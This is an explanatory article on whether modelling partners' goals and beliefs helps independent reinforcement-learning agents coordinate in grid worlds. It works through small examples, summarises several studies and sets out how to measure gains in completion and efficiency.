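# Whether modelling other agents' mental states helps independent reinforcement-learning agents coordinate in grid worlds

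## Independent learners, grid worlds and models of other agents' minds

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more of it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same environment. In the cooperative case, they form a team and all receive the same reward. An independent learner on such a team updates its behaviour using only its own observations, actions and rewards. It is not told what its partners, the other agents on the team, can see or have learned. Its learning rule treats them as part of the environment.

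People who work together usually keep track of what their colleagues know, want and are about to do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Researchers have tried to give artificial agents something similar with a partner model, meaning any representation of a partner's beliefs, goals, abilities or likely actions. Experiments in small grid worlds can test, with little compute, whether partner models help independent learners finish shared tasks.

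### A small grid task

In *Laser Learning Environment*, Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues (2024) built a grid world with most of the usual features. In the map they study most closely, four coloured agents start on a grid of 12 by 13 cells, and each must reach an exit. At every step, an agent moves north, east, south or west, or stays put. Walls block movement, and if two agents try to enter the same cell, both stay where they are. Laser beams cross the map and kill any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the beam's own colour can stand in it and shield the others while they pass. The team earns a point for each agent that reaches an exit and for each of four gems collected, plus one more when all the agents have exited. A death ends the episode with a penalty. An episode lasts at most 78 steps, though perfect play takes only about 30.

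Learning agents find this hard. After a million training steps, at most half of the agents reached an exit, whether they learned independently or were trained with one of two centralised methods. Molinghen and colleagues attribute the failure to poor exploration, since agents get no reward for blocking a beam and so rarely explore beyond the beams. Modelling what a partner knows would not obviously have fixed this, because every agent could see the whole grid.

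What each agent knows starts to matter when it can see only part of the grid. Suppose each agent sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it. The yellow agent, about to cross the red beam, may not know whether the red agent is still standing in the beam further along. The red agent may not know that yellow has already crossed, so red can leave the beam.

The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where:

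- I is the set of agents, n of them.
- S is the set of states. In the laser grid a state fixes the position of every agent, gem and beam. A distribution b₀ gives the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** contains one action from each agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
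- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and the function O gives the probability of each joint observation after a given joint action and resulting state.
- H is the horizon, or step limit, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i never sees the state s. Its policy maps its local history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, to an action. A recurrent policy carries a memory state from step to step in place of the full history, while a reactive policy uses only the current observation. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse. They also make it harder to model a partner, because the agent has no record of where the partner was five steps ago or what it could see from there.

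Histories also make the number of possible policies enormous. With two agents, five actions, two possible observations and three steps, each agent can face seven observation histories, so it has 5⁷, or 78,125, deterministic policies, and the pair has about 6.1 billion. Finding the best pair by search is infeasible for anything the size of the laser grid, so researchers let the agents learn.

### Learning alone while others learn

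Independent Q-learning is the simplest way to do it. Each agent keeps a table (or a neural network) of values Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here r is the team reward, hᵢ′ is the history extended by the latest action and observation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is a learning rate that sets how far the old estimate moves. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate. The rule has no term for any partner, so it needs little memory. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent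 learners store 42 values per state between them, while a learner that keeps a value for every joint action stores 6⁷, or 279,936.

The partners have not gone away, however. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, show that the value an agent attaches to its own action is really an average over whatever its partners do at the same time, weighted by how often they do it. When their habits change, the average is out of date. Picture two agents on either side of a one-cell doorway, where entering earns 1 if the partner waits and 0 if both try to enter:

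- Partner waits 90% of the time: entering is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- Partner now waits 20% of the time: entering is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

The agent's table still holds 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expected estimate drops below 0.5 only after nine more attempts, and by then the partner, which is also learning, may have changed again. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The environment's rules are fixed, but they seem to drift from one agent's position. The proof that Q-learning converges for a single agent assumes no such drift, so it does not apply here. Amato points out that if the partner's policy were fixed, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem.

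Exploration adds further noise, because learners sometimes try random actions. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Molinghen and colleagues ended their training with ε at 0.05. At that rate, at least one of four agents still explores on nearly one step in five.

The doorway also shows why a partner model might help. The payoffs of 1 and 0 never changed, but the partner's habits did. An agent that stored the payoffs separately from an estimate of how often its partner waits could revise the estimate by watching, without walking into the partner nine times. But in longer tasks the value of a joint action depends on what the partner does afterwards, so a stored value becomes outdated too when the partner's habits change. The agent also needs evidence of what its partner does, and strict independent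 learning supplies only the agent's own observations, so the partner must be in view or leave traces.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Amato describes, is also a simpler remedy that does not model the partner. It uses a larger learning rate when outcomes are better than expected than when they are worse, so that an agent does not abandon a good action because its partner made a mistake. If adding a partner model improves on plain independent Q-learning, the gain may therefore be no larger than a second learning rate would give.

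The other common baseline is independent PPO, or IPPO, in which each agent runs proximal policy optimisation. Instead of deriving its actions from a table of values, the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect, and actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. That margin over expectation is the advantage, A. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, the agent maximises the average of

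min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ε is now a small constant, often 0.2, that has nothing to do with exploration. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability by more than about a fifth in one update.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested this on team battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one hard map, IPPO won a median of 80% of test games, while a similar method whose critic sees the full game state won none. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps in the comparison, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping reduces non-stationarity, which is plausible because if every agent changes in small steps, so does every agent's environment. StarCraft is very different from a small grid world,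 but the result supports judging a partner model by whether it improves on a good independent learner, which plain Q-learning often is not.

### What "decentralised" covers

IPPO as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran it was not fully independent, because all the agents shared one set of network weights. Papers in this field use "decentralised" for at least three conditions, which need not go together:

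- Decentralised execution: each agent, once trained, acts on its own local history.
- Decentralised training: no information passes between agents while they learn, so they share no observations, network or critic.
- No communication: the agents send each other no messages, during training or afterwards.

Many studies meet only the condition on execution. Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution by far the most popular form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Under this approach, training may use every agent's observations, or even the true state, as long as each agent can later act alone. He also puts IPPO with shared weights in this category, calling it "not technically decentralized", but notes that versions with separate weights can still perform well. *CoDreamer* (2024) presents a baseline of "fully decentralised" agents that neither communicate nor model each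 other, but a single shared network trains on the experience of all of them. Other work described as fully decentralised lets agents exchange messages throughout, which Amato prefers to call distributed or networked learning.

Shared weights matter more for this subject than for most, because an agent that runs the same network as its partner already has an excellent model of the partner's behaviour in its own policy and lacks only the partner's observations. Separately trained learners start without such a model. Results from agents with shared weights may therefore not carry over to them, and it is hard to predict whether those results would overstate or understate the benefit of modelling other agents.

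### Actions, goals and beliefs

Most researchers use "theory of mind" to mean the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to act on those attributions. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, define its order as the number of times a reasoner can switch from one mind's perspective to another's. A zeroth-order agent reasons only about facts and observable behaviour, such as whether the beam is on or whether red is moving north. A first-order agent can represent that red believes the beam is off, and a second-order agent can represent that red believes yellow believes the beam is off. Children manage first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks at around eight, according to *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, and adults' theory of mind is also limited.

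Researchers in artificial intelligence also use the term "theory of mind" for many other things. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticises the field for working without a rigorous definition. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) lists, under the heading "With Theory of Mind", a method that rewards agents for causally influencing what others do, although an agent can do this without representing anyone's beliefs.

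Partner models differ in what they represent. Suppose yellow takes a gem from the corner of the grid while red is out of sight. An action model assigns probabilities to red's next move from patterns in its past moves. A goal model represents red as wanting a gem. If it also treats red as acting sensibly given the actual state of the grid, it predicts that red will head for one of the remaining gems. A belief model represents red as still believing the gem is in the corner, and predicts that red will walk to that empty cell. An action model could make the same prediction if similar episodes had come up often enough in training, but it would have learned a regularity in movement without representing what red believes.

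Psychologists arrived at a similar distinction through an argument about apes. Phillips and Norby recount in *Factive Theory of Mind* that Premack and Woodruff claimed in 1978 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind because they could pick out the solution to another agent's problem. Several philosophers replied that a chimpanzee could do this from its own knowledge of which solutions fit which problems, without representing anyone's goal. Tests of false belief rule out this kind of explanation. In the classic test, somebody puts an object in one place and leaves, a second person moves it, and the child has to say where the first will look. A child who answers with the object's actual location gets it wrong. If the absent person's belief is true, that answer is correct, so the test can't show whether the child is representing the belief, as *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children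 with ASD* notes of its own filler questions.

Grid agents can also predict a partner's behaviour without representing its beliefs. An agent that expects its partner to head for the nearest exit may be using only its own map. Inferring a goal still counts as theory of mind on the broad definition, because goals are mental states. The strict definition requires the agent to represent how its partner takes the world to be, separately from its own view, so that the two can differ. Of the three kinds of partner model, only a belief model has to meet that requirement.

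Phillips and Norby think false belief is too narrow a test. In one experiment they cite, monkeys stole grapes from a silent box rather than a noisy one when the experimenter was not looking (12 of 14), but the preference disappeared when he was looking (11 of 16 tried the noisy box). They count keeping track of what someone else knows, separately from what one knows oneself, as theory of mind. The difference between tracking knowledge and representing false belief matters less in a grid world than one might expect. An agent that records which cells its partner has seen, and doesn't update the record when those cells later change out of the partner's sight, represents a false belief even if its designers don't call it that.

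All three kinds of partner model could be useful, though an action model may well be enough for many tasks. The test for each is to add it to an independent learner, change nothing else, and measure the effect on the team's completion rate and efficiency. Completion rate is the share of episodes in which the team reaches its goal within the step limit, and efficiency is higher when the team gets there with fewer steps, collisions or wasted moves. The results may depend on whether the partners are the ones the learner trained with. The baseline learner may also already model its partners, because a recurrent policy can form an implicit model of them in memory from task reward alone. An explicit model then has less to add.

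## When knowing a partner's goal or belief changes the best move

A partner model helps only if it changes what the agent does. How often that happens depends on the task, and in a small enough task one can calculate before any training how much a partner model could help at most.

### Two doors

Take a constructed example. An agent reaches its goal in 6 steps through door 1 or in 8 steps through door 2. Its partner uses either door with probability one half, and if both choose the same door, the agent loses 5 more steps. An agent that knows only these odds compares two averages:

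- Door 1: 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 steps.
- Door 2: 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5 steps.

It takes door 1 every time. An independent Q-learner would come to the same choice from experience.

An agent that knew the partner's door in advance would take the other one. This would take 6 steps half the time and 8 steps the other half, for an average of 7. Perfect knowledge saves 1.5 steps per episode, which is the most any partner model can save here.

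Suppose a model predicts the partner's door correctly with probability q, whichever door the partner uses, and the agent always takes the door the model didn't predict. A correct prediction leads to 7 steps on average and a wrong one to 12, so the expected number of steps is 7q + 12(1 − q), or 12 − 5q. This is lower than the 8.5 steps expected without a model only if q is above 70%. A model that is right 60% of the time gives some information about the partner, but following it takes 9 steps on average, half a step more than having no model. An agent could learn to ignore such a model, but then it gains nothing from it.

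If the agent must stand still for one step to watch its partner, the expected number of steps rises to 13 − 5q, and the model helps only when q is above 90%. Watching for two steps never helps, because even perfect knowledge saves only 1.5 steps.

The cost of a clash matters just as much. Door 2 is 2 steps longer, so if a clash costs 2 steps or fewer, the agent should take door 1 even when it knows the partner is there, and the knowledge is worth nothing. For a larger clash cost c, the accuracy must exceed 1/2 + 1/c:

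| Cost of a clash | Average steps without a model | Average steps with perfect knowledge | Most a model can save | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | no accuracy is enough |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | above 83% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7 | 1.5 | above 70% |
| 10 | 11 | 7 | 4 | above 60% |

An agent also gains less from modelling a partner with settled habits. If the partner uses door 2 nine times in ten and a clash adds 5 steps, an agent that always takes door 1 needs 6.5 steps on average. Knowing the partner's choice perfectly would save only 0.3 of a step.

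None of this depends on how the agent makes its prediction, so an action model would do as well as an equally accurate belief model. Knowing the partner's beliefs as well as its goal helps when those beliefs change where it goes. Suppose the partner normally takes the door nearest its own goal, but in a fraction f of episodes it wrongly believes that door is locked and uses the other. A model of its goal alone then predicts the correct door with probability 1 − f. Adding perfect knowledge of its beliefs saves a further 5f steps on average, or half a step if the partner is mistaken in one episode out of ten.

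Modelling a partner helps an agent only when four conditions hold. The agent's best action must depend on the partner's hidden goal or belief, the partner's behaviour must reveal that goal or belief, the agent must infer it before committing to an action, and the partner must not change faster than the agent can update its model.

### Goals that change the plan

In some tasks a partner's goal determines what is worth attempting, whereas in the two-door example the partner is only an obstacle. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) adapts a grid task in which two agents must meet on one of four corner tiles. Each corner gives a reward of 1 to some agents and nothing to others, while a tile in the centre gives 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. An agent that steps on any of these tiles is stuck there for the rest of the episode. Ignoring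 travel time, an agent should head for a corner it values only if the chance that its partner will meet it there is above 0.2.

Only one agent learns in this setting. When it shared at least one goal with its partner, every method Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained did about as well as an oracle agent that knew everyone's goals. When the two had no goal in common, all the methods did considerably worse. An agent trained with ordinary PPO chose the right tile less than 30% of the time and otherwise went to corners where nobody would join it. Knowing the partner's goal therefore helped mainly in episodes where that goal made cooperation impossible.

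In a second grid task, where agents collect fruit, a partner model helped more when the learner had less information about its partner's goal. The learner receives a noisy cue to which fruits its partner wants. If it rounded the cue to "wants" or "does not want", whichever was nearer, it would misread each fruit about 1% of the time at the lowest noise level and about 31% at the highest. Taylor-Davies and colleagues added a network trained to predict the partner's actions. This raised the average return by 5.5% at the lowest noise level, by 95.2% at the highest, and by 142.6% when they removed the cue altogether. We would expect this pattern if the network was inferring the partner's goal from its behaviour. But the network also had a memory, while the learner without the network chose its goals from the current observation alone. Some of the gain may therefore have come from remembering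 earlier steps, which a recurrent policy could do without predicting the partner's actions.

### Finding out in time

In *Learning complementary action with differences in goal knowledge* (Karnowski and Hutchins, 2013), two Q-learners push a block across a 20-by-20 grid. The block starts in column 10, and the goal is on the far side in either column 3 or column 17. Only the first agent knows which. In one version, the second agent keeps a probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule, treating the block's column at each step as a draw from a bell curve centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

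With those numbers, a block one column to the left of centre is about nine times as likely if the goal is on the left as if it is on the right, so a single column of drift raises the second agent's estimate that the goal is on the left from 50% to about 90%. Over 5,000 trials, pairs with this tracker learned to keep closer to the intended path than both pairs in which the second agent knew nothing about the goal and pairs in which both agents knew it.

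The last result is suspicious, because an agent that uses its information well cannot gain more from an estimate than from the truth. A difference in rewards probably explains it. The tracking agent learned from the feedback for both paths, weighted by its current belief, while fully informed agents learned from the feedback for the true path alone. Both agents also move the block, so the second agent was partly treating its own pushes as evidence of what its partner wanted. These problems make it hard to tell how much the inference itself helped.

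Episodes are often short, so an agent has to infer its partner's goal early for the knowledge to be of much use. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two agents collect coloured coins and each makes only ten moves. Each has a goal colour that the other can't see, and both do better if they take the two colours into account. Agents that inferred their partner's colour did so early enough to collect more coins of that colour.

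Acting too early on a weak prediction can be worse than waiting. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (*Observe, Share, or Predict?*, 2026) paired language-model agents on household tasks in simulated homes, using four models and four arrangements of what the agents could see and share. Telling the agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16 combinations, which is consistent with agents deferring to each other too readily. These agents did not learn, and the instruction lengthened their prompts, so they are only loosely comparable to trained grid-world agents. Still, an agent at the two doors makes the same mistake when it follows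 a model that is right 60% of the time.

### Partners that keep changing

A model that was accurate when an agent learned it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Vidal and Durfee (2003), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, derived an equation for how an agent's error, the probability that its action is wrong, changes over time. Learning reduces the error, while volatility, the probability that the right action changes from one step to the next, increases it. In their worked example, an agent with 20 possible actions corrects a wrong choice with probability 0.3 at each step and never abandons a right one, while volatility is 0.2. Its next error is then 0.2 plus about 0.545 times its current error, and it settles at 0.44. By the same equation, even an agent that corrected every mistake immediately would be wrong 20% of the time, because what it has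 learned is always one step old.

One can apply the equation to the two doors. Suppose the partner has a favourite door and switches with probability 0.2 after each episode, while the agent's model corrects a wrong prediction with probability 0.3. The error e then follows

e′ = 0.2 + 0.42e

and settles at about 0.34. The model is right about 66% of the time, just short of the 70% it needs. For this model to pay, the partner would have to switch after fewer than about 15% of episodes.

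Volatility rises with the number of partners. If each partner changes its behaviour with probability 0.1, and half of those changes alter the agent's best action, volatility is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, with three partners and 30% with seven. Agents that learn at the same time do struggle on crowded grids. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained Q-learners to reach a single goal cell on grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. The share of episodes in which every agent arrived was high only on small, sparsely populated grids, and it dropped towards zero as the grid filled up.

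Yamaguchi attributes the collapse to agents changing one another's environment as they learn. But the agents shared one network, so they were not fully independent. Yamaguchi measures this drift by the variance of the agents' prediction errors, which congestion could also raise. If congestion was the main problem, better knowledge of partners would help only where a free route existed.

### What agents gain from seeing a partner

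An agent that can see where its partner is may not need a separate model of it. The most direct evidence comes from Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), in which two Q-learning hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid. To catch a prey, both hunters had to be on or next to it. Hunters that sensed only the nearest prey tended to go straight for it, so when there were two prey on the grid, they often chased different ones and failed.

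Tan then added the partner's relative position to what each hunter could sense. The hunters had many more situations to learn about and improved more slowly at first, but they ended up catching prey in fewer steps than hunters that ignored each other. They also did better with a single prey, when they didn't have to choose which one to chase, and Tan suggests that they had learned better ways of closing in. The hunters exchanged no messages and had no component for predicting each other. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* similarly found that the seemingly elaborate teamwork of neural-network predators came from a fairly simple mapping from states to actions.

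Seeing a partner does not always help, though. McDonald, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Multi-Agent Specialization and Coordination in a Gridworld Task*, placed four agents on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four targets. Episodes last at most 31 steps, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for each collision. Only one agent can occupy a target, so the team has to spread out. Each agent learns from its own memories of where it was, which way it moved and what it earned, with more weight on recent or frequent memories. The learning rule comes from a theory of human decision-making rather than standard reinforcement learning, but the agents learn separately, as independent reinforcement learners do.

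McDonald and colleagues varied three features of the task, which made eight conditions:

- Rewards: every target paid 1, or one target paid much more than the rest.
- Starting positions: all four agents started from the same cell, or each from a different one.
- Visibility: an agent knew only its own position, or it also saw any partner in the three-by-three block around it.

Agents learned for 1,000 episodes on each of 11 maps. Coordination was the share of episodes in which the team reached all four targets, and efficiency was the reward an agent earned relative to the penalty for its moves. Specialisation measured how consistently an agent ended up at the same target.

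McDonald and colleagues found that letting agents see each other raised efficiency only when the agents started from different cells. When they started from the same cell, agents that could see each other coordinated worse than agents that could not, particularly when one target was worth much more than the others. The researchers had expected visibility to improve coordination. Equal rewards improved both coordination and efficiency, presumably because no agent had to settle for a poor target.

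The agents that could not see each other managed by specialising. From a common starting point, an agent would learn to go to one particular target even when another was closer. This wasted steps, but agents with different fixed targets have little need to watch each other, just as there is nothing left to learn about a partner that always uses door 2. An agent that can see the others can turn away when one of them is about to take its target, so it specialises less. This probably makes it harder for the others to learn what it will do.

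An agent that can see its partners also has much more to learn. Each of its three partners can be out of view or in one of the eight neighbouring cells, and no two can share a cell, so there are 529 possible arrangements around a single cell. An agent makes at most 31,000 moves in 1,000 episodes, so it will meet many of these situations rarely or never. Tan's hunters needed time before they benefited from the extra input, and longer training might have narrowed or reversed the gap here too.

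Seeing what a partner is doing, as well as where it is, gave more consistent gains among the language-model agents. When Szlatincsán and colleagues let agents in the same room see each other's current activity, unnecessary work fell for all four models, including from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Success rates barely changed. The agents also received their partner's current view of nearby objects, which may account for part of the improvement.

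For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, however, sharing knowledge of objects without showing the partner's activity lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The rate rose to 62.3% when the agents could also see each other's activity. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the model could not connect the new information about objects with what its partner was doing, and so repeated work.

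## How gains in goal completion and efficiency are measured

A partner model can help a team finish more episodes but make the team look slower, depending on how researchers count steps. Researchers also have to rule out other explanations for a gain, because a partner model usually comes with extra memory or a larger network.

### Completion, steps and wasted moves

Grid experiments typically report some of these measures:

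- Completion rate applies to the team as a whole. Some researchers instead report the share of individual agents that arrive, which is higher whenever part of a team gets through.
- Steps to goal can mean the step at which the last agent arrives (the makespan) or every agent's steps added together (the sum of costs). If four agents arrive after 6, 8, 9 and 20 steps, the makespan is 20 and the sum of costs is 43.
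- Ratio to optimal is the smallest possible number of steps divided by the number taken, so 1 is perfect.
- Collisions are attempts to enter an obstacle or a cell that another agent is also trying to enter.
- Redundant moves achieve nothing, such as walking to a target that a partner has already covered.
- Sample efficiency is how little training experience the agents need to reach a given level of performance.

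The rules of the grid affect what these numbers mean. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for pathfinding on partially observable grids. By default, agents that collide stay where they are, as in the laser grid. A collision therefore only delays the agents, and the step count already includes that delay. Counting collisions separately still helps explain where the time went.

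The platform also has two versions of the basic task. In one, the team succeeds only when all agents are on their targets, while in the other an agent disappears when it reaches its target. An agent waiting on its target can block a corridor in the first version but not in the second, so the same policies may have different completion rates.

Some environments need their own measures, such as those used in SymmToM, a grid world about sharing information, and the rate of successful early endings in the card game Yōkai.

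### Counting the failures

In a hypothetical comparison, two teams play the same 100 episodes of at most 50 steps each. The baseline team finishes 60 episodes in 10 steps each and fails the other 40. The team with a partner model finishes the same 60 in 10 steps each, plus 30 harder ones in 20 steps each.

If researchers average over successful episodes only, the baseline's mean is 10 steps and the modelling team's is (60 × 10 + 30 × 20) / 90, or 13.3. The modelling team did at least as well in every episode, but it looks a third slower only because its average includes harder episodes that the baseline never finished.

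Counting each failure as 50 steps reverses the order. The baseline now averages 26 steps and the modelling team 17. The size of this gap depends on the step limit, however. If we assume that the agents behave in the same way under any limit and never finish the episodes they failed, the results are:

| Step limit | Completion, baseline | Completion, with partner model | Average steps, baseline | Average steps, with partner model |
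|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 60% | 90% | 26 | 17 |
| 100 | 60% | 90% | 46 | 22 |

An average that includes failures is therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate and the step limit. Comparing the teams on the episodes both finished also helps. Here both averaged 10 steps, so the partner model did not make the team faster on those episodes, and the whole gain was in completion.

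Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure that combines the two, called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

In the formula for SPL (success weighted by path length), N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode i and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A failure scores zero whatever the step limit. If the shortest paths in the example are 10 steps for the easy episodes and 16 for the hard ones, the baseline scores 0.60 and the modelling team 0.84. SPL can't replace the completion rate either, because an agent that always succeeds by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does an agent that takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest.

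Anderson and colleagues designed SPL for a single agent moving through a building, and it needs adjusting for teams. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL does not penalise pauses. An agent that waits five steps at a doorway for its partner has the same path length as one that walks straight through, yet a good partner model should reduce this kind of delay. On a grid, researchers can replace path length with the number of steps, including waits.

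Studies should compare efficiency scores only on the same maps, because wasted steps lower the score more when the path is short, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes. One extra step lowers the score to 0.80 on a 4-step path but only to 0.95 on a 20-step path.

For a team, the optimal number of steps usually comes from a planner that sees the whole grid and controls every agent. Agents with a partial view may never match that number, however well they model each other, because they also have to explore the grid.

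Measuring sample efficiency requires comparing whole learning curves. In Tan's experiments, for example, the hunters that ignored each other did better early in training but ended up slower. If researchers train a partner model in advance on recorded episodes, they should include those episodes in its training total.

### Comparison agents

Even an accurate measurement of a gain doesn't show that the partner model caused it. Four comparison agents deal with the most likely alternatives:

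| Comparison agent | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same network without the partner model | The gain comes from better tuning or other changes to the code |
| Recurrent network of equal size | The gain comes from memory or extra capacity |
| Oracle agent that knows the partner's true hidden state | A partner model shows no gain because the task leaves nothing to gain |
| Same partner model with shuffled or random partner data | The gain comes from an extra input or training objective, whatever its content |

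An ablation runs the same network without one component. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) and found that roughly 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation. They also found that papers reported different scores for QMIX, a popular algorithm, on the same StarCraft map, even when they used the same version of the game and the same length of training. A researcher who copies a baseline's score from an earlier paper may therefore be measuring a difference in code. Rerunning the baseline and tuning it with the same compute budget as the new method is much safer.

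Sharing one random number generator between the agent and the environment can spoil even a careful ablation. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of a network with and without an auxiliary head, an extra output that learns a side task such as predicting a partner's next move. The larger network draws more random numbers when it starts up, so the two versions face different random events even with the same seed. With separate generators, researchers can give both versions the same sequence of maps and compare them run by run, which removes some of the noise.

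The recurrent baseline matters because many partner models include memory. In the fruit-collecting task, a recurrent learner of the same size would have shown how much of the 95% gain came from memory alone.

Comparing an oracle agent with the baseline shows how much a partner model could help. In the two-door task, a model that is right 80% of the time saves half a step out of a possible 1.5, or a third. If a trained oracle does no better than the baseline, a partner model's failure to help on that task is weak evidence against the model. But the oracle must learn well for this comparison to be useful, and the fully informed pairs in Karnowski and Hutchins's block-pushing experiment apparently did not.

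Researchers make a shuffled control by giving the partner model data from a different episode, so the inputs look realistic but carry no information about the current partner. Random noise is a weaker control because the network may learn to ignore inputs that look nothing like real behaviour.

If performance falls when researchers shuffle the data only at test time, the agent was relying on its partner model, but it might have learned to do just as well without one. Training a separate agent on shuffled data from the start shows whether accurate partner information improves performance.

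### Why the training run is the unit

A training run produces one set of policies. Testing them on thousands of episodes measures those policies precisely, but the same code with a different random seed may produce much better or worse ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings except for the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016.

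Suppose a method completes 70% of episodes on average, and its true completion rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With n runs and E test episodes per run, the standard error of the measured average is roughly

√[ (0.08² + 0.7 × 0.3 / E) / n ]

Five runs with 100 test episodes each give a standard error of 4.1 points. Testing each run for 10,000 episodes lowers it only to 3.6 points, while using 20 runs with 100 episodes each lowers it to 2.1. Treating the 50,000 episodes from five runs as independent would give an apparent standard error of 0.2 points, which would make almost any difference look real. Agents that train together count as one run because each has adapted to the others.

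To find out how many runs a comparison needs, one can use the standard formula

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gain to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, puts the requirement at 16 runs for a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain. Those figures imply a spread of about 5 points between runs. With a spread of 8 points, a 5-point gain would need about 40 runs per method.

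Few researchers can do that. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that most work in deep reinforcement learning uses three to ten runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, and drew smaller samples from those runs to see what researchers with fewer runs would have concluded. They estimate that reliable comparisons of median scores would take 50 to 100 runs, and recommend two tools that make better use of a small number of runs.

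The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the run scores, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. It varies less than the median from one sample to the next, and a few extreme runs can't dominate it as they can the ordinary mean.

The stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the interquartile mean. It randomly resamples each task's runs with replacement, keeping the original number of runs per task, then recalculates the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals work well with ten runs but are too narrow with three.

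The interquartile mean can hide runs in which agents fail to coordinate. Suppose eight runs complete 5%, 10%, 85%, 88%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 95% of episodes. The ordinary mean is 69.5%, but the interquartile mean is 88.5% because it excludes the two highest runs and the two lowest, in which the agents never learned to work together. If a partner model helped mainly by preventing such failures, the interquartile mean would not reflect that benefit. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show the two failures.

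Gorsane and colleagues propose ten training runs per method, with 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps. For the final score, they test the best joint policy from training on 320 episodes. They recommend the interquartile mean with 95% bootstrap intervals when combining results across tasks. Many of the papers they reviewed fell well short of this standard, and a third had no proper measure of uncertainty.

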